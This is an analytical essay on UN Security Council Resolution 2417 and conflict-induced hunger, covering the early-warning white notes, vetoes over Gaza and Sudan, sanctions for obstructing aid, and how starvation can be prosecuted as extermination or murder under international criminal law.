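In paragraph 9, the Council recalls that it has sanctioned people who obstruct aid and can consider doing so again, but it imposes no new sanctions. In paragraph 10, it "strongly urges" states to investigate starvation within their own jurisdiction and, where appropriate, to take action against those responsible. This request often goes to a government whose own forces are under suspicion.

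The other paragraphs of practical importance concern reporting to the Council. In paragraph 4, the Council invites states and the Secretary-General to tell it about unlawful denials of access that may threaten international peace. In paragraph 12, it asks the Secretary-General to report "swiftly" when there is a risk of conflict-induced famine and widespread food insecurity, and promises to give such reports its full attention.

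### Legal force

Article 25 of the UN Charter requires all members to carry out the Council's decisions, but much of the text of its resolutions is not a decision. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that whether a passage is binding depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the parts of the Charter the Council relied on. When the Council wants to bind states, it usually writes that it "decides" something and cites Chapter VII, which covers threats to the peace.

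In the numbered paragraphs of Resolution 2417, the Security Council recalls, stresses, condemns, urges and requests. The strongest verb, "demanding", is in the preamble and refers to obligations that the warring parties already had. A general who starves a town therefore violates the 1977 Protocols or customary law, with or without the resolution. Brian Lander of the World Food Programme (WFP) says in WFP's *Conflict and hunger* that starvation was already prohibited, and that the resolution added recognition by the world's highest authority.

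The Security Council can refer a situation to the ICC, as it did with Darfur in 2005 and Libya in 2011, but only the court's member states can amend the Rome Statute to add a crime. The preamble to Resolution 2417 says that starvation as a method of warfare "may constitute a war crime". That wording was accurate in May 2018, because the Rome Statute then covered starvation only in international conflicts.

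The requests to the Secretary-General have more effect because he can instruct UN staff to carry them out. *Conflict Induced Hunger* (2023), from the Oxford research institute ELAC, notes that better reporting is the only specific follow-up the resolution requires. The resolution's practical value therefore depends heavily on whether the reports arrive in time and what the Council does with them.

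### From field warning to Council table

Staff of WFP, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and their partners collect the data behind a warning, including food prices, harvest estimates and measurements of malnourished children. The UN's humanitarian coordination office, OCHA, uses these data to write a "white note", a short alert with recommendations that usually only Council members see. Since 2019, one or two elected members have served as informal focal points on hunger. They ask for a meeting, and the Council's members must then agree on what kind of meeting to hold and whether to act afterwards.

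The process can stall before anyone writes a note. In *What can we do to implement UNSCR 2417* (2025), the aid organisation Action Against Hunger urges UN country teams to draft notes without waiting for headquarters or member states to ask. Country teams may hesitate because they need visas and travel permits from the same authorities they might accuse in a note. Sudan approved only 60% of aid workers' visa applications in February 2025, according to the same document. The UN has special representatives for children in armed conflict and for sexual violence in war, but none for hunger.

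Action Against Hunger's *Preventing conflict and hunger* (2024) counts seven white notes in almost six years. Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council's work, gives dates for the first four in *Conflict and Food Security* (2022). The right-hand column lists what followed each note, but the note did not always cause it.

| White note | Places | What the Council did next |
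|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | South Sudan | Discussed it in closed consultations, under "any other business" |
| October 2018 | Yemen | Held a meeting; in December, endorsed a ceasefire around the port of Hodeidah |
| September 2020 | DR Congo, north-east Nigeria, South Sudan, Yemen | Held one discussion on conflict and hunger |
| May 2021 | Tigray, Ethiopia | Held an informal dialogue |
| Mid-2023 | Burkina Faso, DR Congo, Haiti | Held an informal dialogue |
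| February 2024 | Gaza | Held a meeting; in March, demanded a ceasefire for Ramadan |
| March 2024 | Sudan | Held a meeting; in June, demanded an end to the siege of El Fasher |

The seven notes came over about seventy months, an average of one every ten months, while a child who loses access to enough food can show signs of acute malnutrition within two weeks. No note followed the Tigray note for roughly two years, although the number of people in acute hunger mainly because of conflict had risen from 99 million in 2020 to 139 million in 2021. In 2021 the United States proposed asking the Secretary-General for two reports a year on conflict and hunger, but the Council could not agree because some members thought the existing reporting was adequate.

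Another obstacle is resistance to formal meetings. Security Council Report's *Conflict and Food Insecurity* (2025) describes how African members objected to holding them on the Tigray note and the 2023 note. The Council held informal dialogues instead, which are private conversations with no official record, at which it cannot adopt anything. The African members feared that hunger would become a pretext for discussing countries that were not on the Council's formal agenda, such as Burkina Faso. Governments have some reason to guard against this, since a place on the agenda can lead to sanctions. But their resistance makes the mechanism least effective for new crises, where an early warning would be most useful.

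### Warnings about Sudan and Gaza

In Sudan, the UN did warn the Council before the famine, reporting in its white note of March 2024 that millions of people were at risk of catastrophic hunger. In April aid agencies in Sudan issued a famine prevention plan. In June the Council demanded that the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, end their siege of El Fasher, but the group ignored the demand. In August, five months after the note, analysts confirmed famine in Zamzam, a displacement camp near the city.

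The following January, a UN aid official reminded the Council of the note and called the latest hunger figures shocking but "sadly not surprising" (UN Security Council, *Protection of civilians in armed conflict*, 2025). The siege lasted until the Rapid Support Forces captured El Fasher in October 2025. In November, analysts confirmed famine in the city itself. The Council had known about the hunger, met formally and made a demand, but it did not enforce that demand.

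The veto has been a larger obstacle over Gaza. On 20 November 2024 the United States vetoed a draft that demanded a ceasefire and rejected any effort to starve Palestinians. *U.N. Security Council Draft Resolution S/2024/835* (Human Rights Voices, 2024) records that the other fourteen members voted for it. American diplomats objected that the draft did not make the ceasefire conditional on the release of hostages. Two days earlier, Russia had vetoed a draft on protecting civilians in Sudan that the other fourteen members also supported.

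After analysts confirmed famine in Gaza in August 2025, the Council's ten elected members jointly presented another draft, stressing that the famine was "not projected, not declared — confirmed" (UN Security Council, 2025). The United States vetoed it too. American diplomats disputed the famine finding at Council meetings and blamed Hamas for diverting aid. Food supplies improved after a ceasefire took effect in October 2025.

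### Sanctions for blocking aid

Sanctions could put pressure on individuals without a trial or proof of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. A listed person usually faces a travel ban and a freeze on assets abroad. Before 2018, the Council was already using sanctions against people who blocked aid. In 2010, for example, its Somalia committee listed the armed group al-Shabaab, partly for obstructing relief.

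The clearest later example is Paul Malong, a former South Sudanese army chief. The Council sanctioned him in Resolution 2428 of July 2018, partly for ordering his troops in 2015 to stop aid from crossing the Nile to hungry civilians. The same resolution imposed an arms embargo on South Sudan. Action Against Hunger counts it as a success of the white notes, but the South Sudan note dates from August, a month too late to have prompted it. Resolution 2417 itself may have had some influence, because the Council repeated its language about conflict-induced food insecurity.

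In 2019 the Council's Mali committee listed Ahmed Ag Albachar, a businessman in the northern town of Kidal, on grounds that included obstructing aid. That listing lapsed in 2023, when Russia vetoed the renewal of the Mali sanctions. All three listings concerned obstructing aid rather than starvation as a method of warfare, and al-Shabaab and Malong were accused of many other acts as well.

Such listings are few, probably because the committees work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can block a name. Security Council Report's *Conflict and Food Insecurity* (2026) concludes that accountability for starvation remains an underused tool, particularly in Gaza and Sudan, and suggests more consistent sanctions against people who obstruct aid.

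### Resolution 2573 and civilian infrastructure

On 27 April 2021 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2573 on attacks against the infrastructure civilians depend on. If a power station stops, for example, a town can run short of drinkable water even with a full grain store. The Council condemned attacks that deprive civilians of indispensable objects and repeated its 2018 call for warring parties to keep food systems and markets working.

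Resolution 2573 also leaves the criminal law unchanged, but it treats survival as dependent on whole systems. The ICC judges in the Gaza case reasoned similarly about fuel and electricity, though they did not need the resolution because the effects of the cuts were a question of fact. Diplomats now often cite Resolutions 2417 and 2573 together.

### The debates of 2025 and 2026

When Sierra Leone held an open debate on hunger on 17 November 2025, nearly all speakers wanted the Council to treat food security as part of international peace and security. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right body, arguing that conflict causes hunger rather than the reverse and that other UN bodies should also deal with the problem.

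By the next debate, on 25 August 2026, a new war had made the disagreement more concrete. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February, and the fighting had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a third of the world's traded fertiliser. WFP estimated that up to 45 million more people could go hungry if the crisis continued. Denmark chaired the debate and asked in its concept note, *Food Under Fire* (2026), how the Council could use the early-warning mechanism when a regional war endangers food supplies far from the fighting. More than 80 representatives took part, according to IPS's *Consequences of Inaction* (2026).

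Carl Skau, WFP's acting head, helped represent Sweden on the Council when it adopted Resolution 2417. Skau (2026), in *WFP Acting Executive Director's briefing to the UN Security Council*, called waiting for a famine declaration "a total failure of duty". He contrasted Somalia's famine of 2010 to 2012, which killed nearly 260,000 people, with 2017 and 2022, when aid agencies prevented famine by scaling up early, which required funding. In 2022 WFP and its partners reached almost 10 million people in Somalia, while in August 2026 WFP was reaching about 600,000.

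Liberia made the boldest proposal, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Food under fire* (2026). Its ambassador wanted any fighting that disrupts shipping lanes, energy or fertiliser exports to automatically trigger a mandatory UN report, which would lead to targeted sanctions without a famine declaration. The United Nations transcript of the resumed session shows that the Nordic countries asked for clear time frames for action and for the Council to consider restrictive measures. Latvia also called for targeted sanctions, and Denmark wanted more use of satellite data where investigators cannot enter.

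Russia was the most explicit opponent. Its ambassador said that the resolution needed neither "an expanded interpretation" nor new mechanisms, and that the Council had not meant it to cover every effect of a regional crisis on world prices. He gave Gaza as a clear example of what the resolution was for. The American representative cited the resolution against Iran. China condemned the use of hunger as a weapon and supported a UN plan to get fertiliser through the strait, but placed more emphasis on trade barriers and "unilateral measures", by which it mainly means Western sanctions.

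Russia has an interest in a narrow reading, since several speakers accused it of attacking Ukrainian grain ports, but the resolution's text partly supports that reading. In paragraph 12, the Council asks the Secretary-General to report on conflict-induced hunger "in armed conflict contexts". By June 2026 the Gulf crisis had pushed another 2.5 million people into acute hunger in Somalia and 1.3 million in Sri Lanka, according to WFP figures cited by Security Council Report. The Secretary-General should clearly report on Somalia, which is at war. Covering Sri Lanka, which is at peace, would require reading "contexts" to include any country that a distant war affects.

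Liberia's proposal for automatic sanctions would take away the discretion that permanent members use to protect themselves and their allies, and those members could veto it. A deadline for meeting after each white note would be easier to agree on, but the Sudan case shows that a prompt meeting may achieve little.

### Whether the resolution made a difference

Critics can point out that the number of people facing crisis-level hunger in armed conflicts doubled from 74 million, the Council's count in the 2018 preamble, to 147 million by 2025. Action Against Hunger concludes that the resolution has not significantly influenced how parties fight. The doubling is weak evidence on its own, because the number of wars also rose and nobody knows how many people would have gone hungry without the resolution. Sudan is better evidence for the critics, because the mechanism delivered a warning months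 before the famine there, but the siege continued.

Defenders reply that the resolution changed what governments measure and how they talk about hunger. ELAC points to better information, including the regular Hunger Hotspots reports from FAO and WFP, and considers it extremely important that the Council accepted that denying aid can threaten international peace. In 2026 the Council's focal points, Denmark and Bahrain, began holding monthly expert meetings on the hotspots. Supporters also credit the resolution with helping bring about the 2019 amendment to the Rome Statute, but the order of events alone does not show that the resolution caused the amendment.

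Some of the improvement in monitoring is now at risk. Perrine Benoist of Action Against Hunger told the August debate that FEWS NET, the famine early-warning network, was ending its monitoring in Yemen. The change in vocabulary has lasted better, but its effect is limited when members who agree that starvation is unacceptable disagree about who is starving whom.

The resolution may be most useful to criminal law for the record of warnings it creates, because judges can infer what a leader knew from warnings that went unanswered. A prosecutor must show that the accused received the warning. A white note does not prove this because it is sent confidentially to Council members, so public briefings are better evidence.

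Critics who call the resolution an empty promise are therefore mostly right about prevention. The Council promised to give warnings its full attention, but it has often only discussed them privately or made demands it did not enforce. The resolution did create a channel for warnings that the Council previously lacked, so members now have less excuse for ignoring them.

### Hunger without a war

The resolution applies only where there is fighting, and almost all of its text is tied to armed conflict. Its scope is a little flexible, since paragraph 1 refers to "armed conflict and violence" and the 2023 white note included Haiti, where gangs cause much of the hunger.

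The resolution is harder to apply when a water ministry diverts a river from 200,000 farmers to data centres in a country at war with its neighbour. Under paragraph 11, the Secretary-General should include the risk of famine, whatever its cause, in his regular reports on countries with armed conflict, so those reports should cover the farmers' hunger. Paragraph 12, which requests a swift alert, does not apply because the ministry's decision, not the war, caused the hunger.

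Neither request applies to a country at peace. China's famine of 1959 to 1961 killed tens of millions of people in peacetime, and a similar famine today would not trigger a white note under Resolution 2417. The Secretary-General could still bring it to the Council under Article 99 of the Charter as a threat to international peace, and the Council could act if nine members agreed and no permanent member vetoed.

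## Extermination by withholding food and medicine

A government that starves people in peacetime can commit extermination, the crime against humanity of mass killing, though not the war crime of starvation. Luciano's *Starvation at the International Criminal Court* examines the Soviet famines of 1932–33 and 1946–47 as if they had happened today in a member state of the court. It cites the legal scholar Randle DeFalco, who considers extermination the most appropriate international crime for peacetime starvation. David Marcus, who has also written on famine and criminal law, thinks the physical elements fit well. A prosecutor would have more trouble proving the mental element and a large enough number of deaths.

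### Words borrowed from the law of genocide

Extermination first appeared as a crime in the Nuremberg Charter of 1945, which listed it next to murder but did not define it. The Czech jurist Egon Schwelb argued soon afterwards that it was meant to cover people too remote from the killing to be charged with murder, such as an official who plans a policy and never meets a victim.

Article 7(2)(b) of the Rome Statute defines extermination to include the "intentional infliction of conditions of life" that are "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population", and gives "the deprivation of access to food and medicine" as an example. Because the definition only "includes" such conditions, mass shootings count as well.

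The legal scholar William Schabas traces the Rome Statute's wording on extermination to the 1948 Genocide Convention, which covers inflicting on a group "conditions of life calculated to bring about its physical destruction". The Statute's drafters replaced "group" with "population" and dropped the requirement of intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group. The victims of extermination can therefore be a country's pensioners, or everyone in a province that votes for an opposition party. The drafters kept the word "calculated", which has caused most of the difficulty since.

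### One death within a mass killing

British law reproduces the court's Elements of Crimes in *The International Criminal Court Act 2001 (Elements of Crimes) Regulations 2001* (2001). For extermination, a prosecutor must prove that:

- the accused killed at least one person, which can include killing by inflicting deadly conditions of life;
- the killing was a mass killing of civilians or took place as part of one;
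- it was also part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians;
- the accused knew of that attack, or intended the conduct to be part of it.

Under one footnote, the killing can be direct or indirect, so an official can commit it by signing an order. Under another, "part of" covers the initial conduct in a mass killing, so the first child to die in a famine is a victim of extermination if thousands of other deaths follow from the same policy.

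The accused does not have to cause all the deaths. An official in charge of a small district where three people starve can be guilty if those deaths are part of a mass killing across the province. According to Case Matrix Network's *Art. 7(1)(b) Crime against humanity of extermination*, the official must be aware of the mass killing and must have direct or oblique intent to cause death. In 2002, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal also required knowledge of a "vast scheme of collective murder", but the tribunal's Appeals Chamber later rejected that as a separate requirement.

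The first element of extermination is a killing, so deprivation that kills nobody does not qualify. Suppose a ministry stops all food deliveries to a camp of 30,000 people, and a relief agency gets through on the twelfth day. Thousands are badly malnourished, but everyone survives. If the ministry did this as a method of warfare, its officials have already committed the war crime of starvation, but they have not committed extermination.

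A prosecutor could object that Article 7(2)(b) refers only to inflicting deadly conditions, not to a death. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* (2000) states that the Elements "assist" the judges and must be consistent with the Statute. But the same document requires judges to construe crimes against humanity strictly. Its elements for the parallel genocide clause require only that the accused inflicted the conditions on someone, so the requirement of a death for extermination was evidently deliberate. Attempted extermination would be the better charge in the camp case, since the Rome Statute also punishes a person who takes a substantial step towards a crime and fails for reasons outside his or her control. The prosecutor would then have to prove what the officials were trying to do.

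### What "calculated" means

In the definition of extermination, "calculated" could mean either "deliberately aimed" or "likely". Under the first meaning, as in "a calculated insult", the accused must have aimed to destroy part of the population. English lawyers have long used the second, as when they say that a trade name is calculated to deceive customers. Under that meaning, the conditions must be of a kind that would destroy part of the population, and the accused's aim matters less.

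The sentence gives some support to the second meaning. "Intentional" already describes how the accused inflicts the conditions, so "calculated" seems to describe the conditions themselves. The history of the phrase can support either side. The genocide clause separately requires intent to destroy the group, so "calculated" can mean "likely" there without removing the need for a purpose. Extermination has no such requirement, so if "calculated" does not supply a purpose, nothing else in the definition does. The French text also points towards purpose. It uses *calculées pour*, which suggests design, while the French genocide clause uses *devant entraîner*, which is closer to "bound to bring about".

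The Rwanda tribunal at first set a low standard of fault for extermination. In 1999 it tried Clément Kayishema, the prefect of Kibuye, and Obed Ruzindana, a businessman, for massacres of Tutsi who had taken refuge in churches, a stadium and the hills of Bisesero. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law reports that the judges held that a person who was aware of taking part in a mass killing could be guilty of extermination if they intended the killing, or were reckless or grossly negligent about whether it would result. The judges gave the example of imprisoning many people and withholding the necessities of life until they die. The tribunal drew on the same formula in 2001 when it tried Ignace Bagilishema, the mayor of a nearby commune.

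Both cases are weak authority for a prosecution based on recklessness. The attackers at Kibuye used guns, grenades and machetes, so the judges did not have to decide whether reckless starvation would be enough. In one case they convicted the two men of genocide but not separately of extermination, and in the other they acquitted Bagilishema on all charges. The tribunal's Appeals Chamber then set a higher standard in the Ntakirutimana case. It referred to conditions that "would inevitably lead to death" and required that the accused intended this result.

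The most thorough discussion is in the 2016 *Appeal Judgement* of the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), a UN-backed court that tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge. An estimated 1.5 to 2 million Cambodians died under Khmer Rouge rule between 1975 and 1979. The case concerned Nuon Chea, the movement's second-in-command, and Khieu Samphan, its head of state. In April 1975 their forces emptied Phnom Penh, driving at least two million people into the countryside on foot. Over the next two years they moved more than 300,000 others between rural areas by truck, boat and train. People died on these journeys from hunger, exhaustion and illness.

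The trial judges had found extermination in both movements because the organisers knew the conditions were "likely" to kill many people. Nuon Chea's lawyers replied that the conditions had to be "calculated" to kill. The appeal judges agreed. After reviewing the cases since Nuremberg, they concluded that the aim of extermination is to eliminate members of a group or population, so merely accepting a risk of deaths is not enough. The perpetrator must have desired the killing, though he need not have been certain that it would succeed.

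The ruling clearly excludes recklessness. It is less clear whether an official who knows that people will die, but would rather they did not, can be guilty of extermination. If the requirement of desire is read literally, the official cannot. But the judges were considering leaders who had ignored a danger, and the Ntakirutimana formula they relied on refers to inevitable death, so it could cover someone who was certain of the outcome. The ECCC was also applying customary law as it stood in 1975, so its reading does not bind the ICC.

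At the ICC, Article 30 should apply because the Elements contain no special mental requirement for the killing in extermination. Unless judges treat "calculated" as an exception, it should be enough that the conditions were deadly and that the accused was virtually certain people would die. That reading gives effect to every word in the definition and seems better for the ICC, but the court has never tried anyone for extermination by hunger.

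The Soviet famine of 1932–33 shows why the standard of intent matters. According to Luciano, the leadership raised Ukraine's grain quota by 44%, exported much of the grain to obtain foreign credit, and continued after repeated warnings of mass death, knowing that people were starving. Those warnings would be central to the prosecution's case if virtual certainty that people would die is enough to establish intent. If the accused must have desired the deaths, defence lawyers could argue that Stalin wanted the grain, and the prosecutor would have to show that he also wanted the peasants to die.

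### When reckless starvation is murder

In 2016 the Cambodian appeal judges also held that recklessness, or *dolus eventualis*, is enough for murder as a crime against humanity. They therefore reclassified the deaths during the rural transfers as murder. The prosecutors had warned that separate definitions would produce an anomaly, because someone could murder people on a massive scale without committing extermination. The judges replied that murder and extermination are different crimes, and that at Nuremberg extermination had covered much of what lawyers now call genocide.

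The court applied the lower standard again in its last major case. By then Nuon Chea had died, and Khieu Samphan was appealing alone against convictions that covered farming cooperatives, two dam sites and an airfield. According to the ECCC's *Transcript of Appeal Judgment* (2022), he denied that people at the Tram Kak cooperatives had died from starvation and poor medical care. He also disputed a finding that overseers at the 1st January Dam knew there was too little food and medicine but kept pushing labourers to finish the work. For the airfield and the Trapeang Thma Dam, he blamed factors beyond the authorities' control. The judges rejected all his arguments and upheld the findings of murder.

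The appeal judges also extended Khieu Samphan's responsibility for those deaths. Ciorciari's *Introductory Note to Case 002/02* explains that the trial judges had treated him as only an accomplice to murder at several worksites and security centres. The appeal judges convicted him as a member of a joint criminal enterprise, a group that shares a criminal plan. They held that such a plan can include crimes whose commission is "neither desired nor certain", if the accused knew they were a possible consequence and went ahead. His defence that he had pursued a socialist revolution failed, and the judges affirmed his life sentence.

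The table applies these standards to the official who requisitions a district's grain.

| What the official thinks about the deaths | Extermination, Rwanda trial judges (1999) | Extermination, ECCC (2016) | Murder, ECCC (2016 and 2022) | Extermination or murder under Article 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does not want them, but knows they will happen | Yes | No, if read literally | Yes | Yes |
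| Sees a serious risk and accepts it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Never thinks about them, in gross disregard of duty | Yes | No | No | No |

In Cambodia, a reckless planner who escaped conviction for extermination still faced life imprisonment for murder. Under the ICC's Rome Statute, the same planner would have committed neither crime, because Article 30 applies to both.

### How large a part of the population

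Judges have never set a percentage of the population that must die for killings to count as extermination. In 2001, in the trial of General Radislav Krstić over the Srebrenica massacre, the Yugoslavia tribunal spoke of "a numerically significant part of the population". In 2013, in the case of Stojan Župljanin, a Bosnian Serb police chief, it accepted as extermination incidents in which twenty people died. By 2016 the ECCC judges could cite findings of extermination based on thousands of killings and others based on fewer than sixty. Judges look at when and where the victims died, how the killers chose them, and whether the killers were targeting a group or particular individuals.

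The victims need not belong to a protected group. In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote that extermination covers killing people who "do not share any common characteristics". The Rwanda tribunal's statute required the wider attack to be discriminatory, but the Rome Statute has no such requirement for extermination.

Twenty deaths is a low figure for a famine. The harder problem is that famine deaths are scattered. A massacre usually happens in one place over a few hours, while hunger may kill five people in one village in March and eight in another the following winter. Several trial chambers at the Yugoslavia tribunal were willing to add separate incidents together. The Rwanda tribunal's Appeals Chamber was stricter in 2011, in the case of the army colonel Théoneste Bagosora. It required the killings to amount to one and the same crime, and refused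 to combine killings by different perpetrators, in different prefectures and circumstances, over two months.

A prosecution for a slow famine could fail if judges look at each village separately. A prosecutor's best answer is that all the deaths result from one decision, such as a national grain quota, even if hundreds of local officials enforced it. That seems right in principle, since the Bagosora judges were concerned about unrelated attacks, and a quota links the deaths in different villages, whereas killings at separate roadblocks may have no such link.

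The prosecutor would still have to prove the deaths. The Cambodian case failed on this point as well as on intent. For the rural transfers, the trial judges had relied on a few eyewitnesses, among them a railway worker who saw decomposing bodies beside the track but could not say how many. They called the proven deaths a "representative sample" of deaths on a massive scale. The appeal judges thought it plausible that many more people had died, but noted that the trial judges had never estimated whether the total was in the dozens, the hundreds or the thousands. The deaths the appeal judges could accept had occurred in different provinces over two years and were too few for extermination, whether considered separately or together.

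### Taking food away and ceasing to supply it

The article refers to deprivation of *access* to food and medicine, which is broader than taking them away. It therefore covers closing a town's only road, banning its people from the market, or confiscating their fishing boats.

It is less obvious whether a government deprives people of access when it simply stops supplying them. The tribunals have accepted that extermination can consist of omissions as well as acts. In his 2022 appeal, Khieu Samphan objected that the findings of murder at four sites rested partly on omissions, although the trial judges had not first identified a duty to act. The appeal judges found no error. The law is less settled at the ICC because governments dropped a general provision on omissions while negotiating the Rome Statute.

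Criminal law normally punishes an omission only when the person had a duty to act, as a jailer has a duty to feed prisoners. The verb "deprive" suggests a further test of whether the victims had any other way to get food. The Khmer Rouge had abolished money and markets and made people eat in communal kitchens, so when the authorities cut the ration, they reduced people's only lawful source of food. By contrast, a foreign government that ends its food aid to another country may know that people will die, but it has not blocked anyone's access to food from other sources, and international law does not generally oblige it to keep giving.

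Ending a bread subsidy while the markets stay open is an intermediate case. If most families can still afford enough bread, judges are unlikely to call this deprivation. The argument for deprivation is stronger if the government's own figures show that a million people have no other means of eating, and if it has taken their land or forbidden them to leave the region to find work. No international court has decided such a case. Medicine raises the same problem, since many patients can get dialysis or insulin only from a public hospital, and closing the pharmacy may deprive them of access as completely as a blockade.

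### The missing charge in the Gaza warrants

ICC judges considered extermination by deprivation in November 2024, when deciding on warrants for Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the lack of food, water, electricity, fuel and medical supplies had created conditions in Gaza "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of the civilian population", as Quell reported for the Associated Press. They also found that civilians had died as a result, including children who died of malnutrition and dehydration.

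This is almost the wording of Article 7(2)(b). For these deaths, however, the judges approved the allegation of murder but not extermination, because the prosecutor's material up to 20 May 2024 did not establish every element of extermination, according to Middle East Eye.

The published summary does not identify the missing element, but the other findings narrow it down. The judges accepted that people had died and that the conditions were deadly. They must also have accepted that there was an attack on civilians, because murder as a crime against humanity requires one. The remaining elements are the mass killing and the accused's awareness of it. Most likely, the prosecutor had documented too few deaths from hunger and lack of medicine by May 2024. The judges may instead have doubted that the two men meant to kill on a large scale, but that would be hard to reconcile with a finding that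 the conditions were "calculated" to destroy, unless they used the word to mean "likely".

On the same day, the court issued a warrant for the Hamas commander Mohammed Deif, who has since been confirmed dead. That warrant did include extermination, for the attack on Israel in October 2023, according to JURIST's *ICC seeks arrests of Netanyahu, Hamas commander for alleged war crimes* (2024). The scale was not in doubt, because the attackers killed about 1,200 people, nearly all in one day.

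The refusal was not an acquittal, and a prosecutor can ask the judges to add crimes to a warrant. Analysts did not confirm famine in Gaza until August 2025, long after the period the judges considered. Any new request would need better evidence of how many people had died and why.

### Proving deaths when disease is the immediate cause

A death certificate listing measles is a weak defence to a charge of starving the victim. In the Čelebići case, about a prison camp in Bosnia, judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a wrongdoer must take the victim as he finds him. The accused's conduct must contribute to the death but need not be its only cause. If a malnourished child dies of measles but would have survived with enough food, the person who withheld the food contributed to the death. The same applies if hunger shortened a sick old man's life by a few months.

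It is difficult to show which deaths would not have happened without the deprivation. Epidemiologists usually estimate excess mortality, the number of deaths above the expected number. Suppose that a ministry halves the food supply to a district of 100,000 people from January to June. Clinic and burial records show 2,900 deaths in those six months, and doctors attributed only 150 of them to hunger. The district averaged 500 deaths in the same months of earlier years. A flood in March drowned 200 people. There was also a measles outbreak, which affected a neighbouring district of the same size too. That district received its full food supply and recorded 600 deaths instead of its usual 500.

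| Step | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Recorded from January to June | 2,900 |
| Less the usual number for those months | −500 |
| Less people who drowned in the flood | −200 |
| Less the extra deaths that measles would have caused among people with enough food | −100 |
| Deaths attributable to the cut in food | 2,100 |

The estimate is fourteen times the number of deaths that doctors attributed to hunger. The neighbouring district is important because it separates people who would have died of measles anyway from those who died because they were also hungry. (Leaving out the drownings, the district had about 15 deaths a day, below the famine threshold of 20, so there can be strong evidence of extermination where analysts would find no famine.)

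Defence lawyers would challenge each line of the table. Families may have left the district, which would lower the expected number of deaths, or buried relatives without telling anyone, which would hide some of the actual deaths. If the statisticians' range were 1,400 to 2,800, a court that needs proof beyond reasonable doubt should use the lower figure, which would still be far more than judges have required.

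The Cambodian judges had much poorer figures. For the evacuation of Phnom Penh, the trial judges had relied partly on the historian Ben Kiernan, who interviewed 36 evacuees. Their groups totalled 376 people, of whom two died, a baby and an elderly woman. That rate, 0.53%, gives about 10,600 deaths among two million people. Nuon Chea's lawyers argued that about 4,000 people would have died in those weeks anyway. Subtracting that number leaves about 6,600 excess deaths.

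The ECCC judges considered the sample too small to prove the total beyond reasonable doubt, and a simple calculation supports them. Even if the 376 people had been a random sample, two deaths would be compatible with a total from about 1,300 to 38,000. The lower end is below the defence's figure for normal mortality. At the normal rate, a group of that size would average 0.75 deaths and would have two or more by chance about one time in six. The sample was also not random, since it came from survivors who could be interviewed.

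The judges were less careful with the defence's argument about normal mortality. They answered it with the rule that a wrongdoer takes the victim as he finds him. This rule covers a frail woman who died sooner because soldiers made her walk, but it does not show that the march contributed to every death along the road. Some of those 4,000 people might have died on the same day at home. Even with this rule, prosecutors need a baseline for normal mortality to separate such deaths from those the march contributed to.

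Judges do accept estimates based on cautious figures. In the same case, witnesses described trucks taking officials of the defeated government to Tuol Po Chrey, where Khmer Rouge soldiers shot them. The trial judges took the lower figures from the evidence they trusted, ten trucks with 25 people in each, and found that at least 250 had died. The appeal judges approved the method and agreed that this was extermination, although the evidence included no bodies or list of names. But they reversed the two leaders' convictions for it because the evidence did not tie the killings to a policy of theirs. Karnavas, in *Sketches of the ECCC Supreme Court Chamber’s Judgement in Case 002/01*, notes that the appeal judges upheld the murder convictions but reversed those for extermination.

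Prosecutors also cannot identify individual victims from a mortality estimate. According to the ECCC's *Summary of the Supreme Court Chamber Appeal Judgement* (2016), they must prove individual instances of killing beyond reasonable doubt to establish murder, and the first element of extermination at the ICC likewise requires the killing of at least one person. In the hypothetical district, the prosecutor could choose ten children whose clinic cards show normal weight in December, steady weight loss after the cut, and death from measles or diarrhoea in May. Doctors could testify that hunger contributed to each death, and the prosecutor could then use the mortality estimate to show that the ten deaths were part of a mass killing.

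## When a policy counts as an attack on civilians

Every crime against humanity requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, so a prosecutor who has proved ten deaths within a mass killing must still prove that attack. In a war, shelling and massacres usually make it easy to prove. In a peacetime famine, tax collectors and ration clerks may have carried out the policy, and defence lawyers can argue that it was a disastrous economic programme rather than an attack.

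The policy requirement keeps ordinary crime out of international courts. Local police would deal with a poisoner who kills thirty customers, but the case may be one for the ICC if a government organised the poisonings. When governments negotiated the Rome Statute, some wanted the court to act only if an attack was both widespread and systematic. They compromised by requiring only one of the two, but defining "attack" so that it always involves many acts and a policy. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Appeals Chamber held in 2002 that customary law does not require a policy, so a national court that applies customary law might convict someone whom the ICC would have to acquit.

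### The parts of an attack

Article 7(2)(a) defines an attack as "a course of conduct involving the multiple commission of acts" on the article's list, against civilians, under a state's or organisation's policy to commit such an attack. Starvation is not on the list, so it counts towards the attack only if the deprivation amounts to a listed crime, such as murder, extermination or another inhumane act. A price rise that leaves two million people eating two meals a day instead of three is probably none of these, despite its scale. The accused needs to commit only one listed act, provided it is part of the attack.

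The words "widespread" and "systematic" exclude very little in a famine. Luciano takes their definitions from the Rwanda tribunal. In 1998 the tribunal described a widespread attack as massive, frequent, large-scale action against many victims. In 2000 it described a systematic attack as organised action that follows a regular pattern, on the basis of a common policy, and uses substantial public or private resources. Almost any national famine is large enough to be widespread. Any working tax system is organised, regular and expensive, so a grain levy can easily look systematic.

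The policy requirement is much harder to meet. A policy need not be written down, and ICC judges have accepted that it need not come from the highest level of the state. In the Bemba case in 2016, trial judges listed signs from which a court can infer a policy, including planning, a recurring pattern of violence, the use of public resources, and official statements or instructions. A recurring pattern is good evidence of a policy when soldiers rape and pillage in village after village, but it is weaker evidence in a case about grain collection, because nobody disputes that the government had a policy of collecting grain. The prosecutor has to show a policy of attacking people, and official statements and instructions are likely to matter most.

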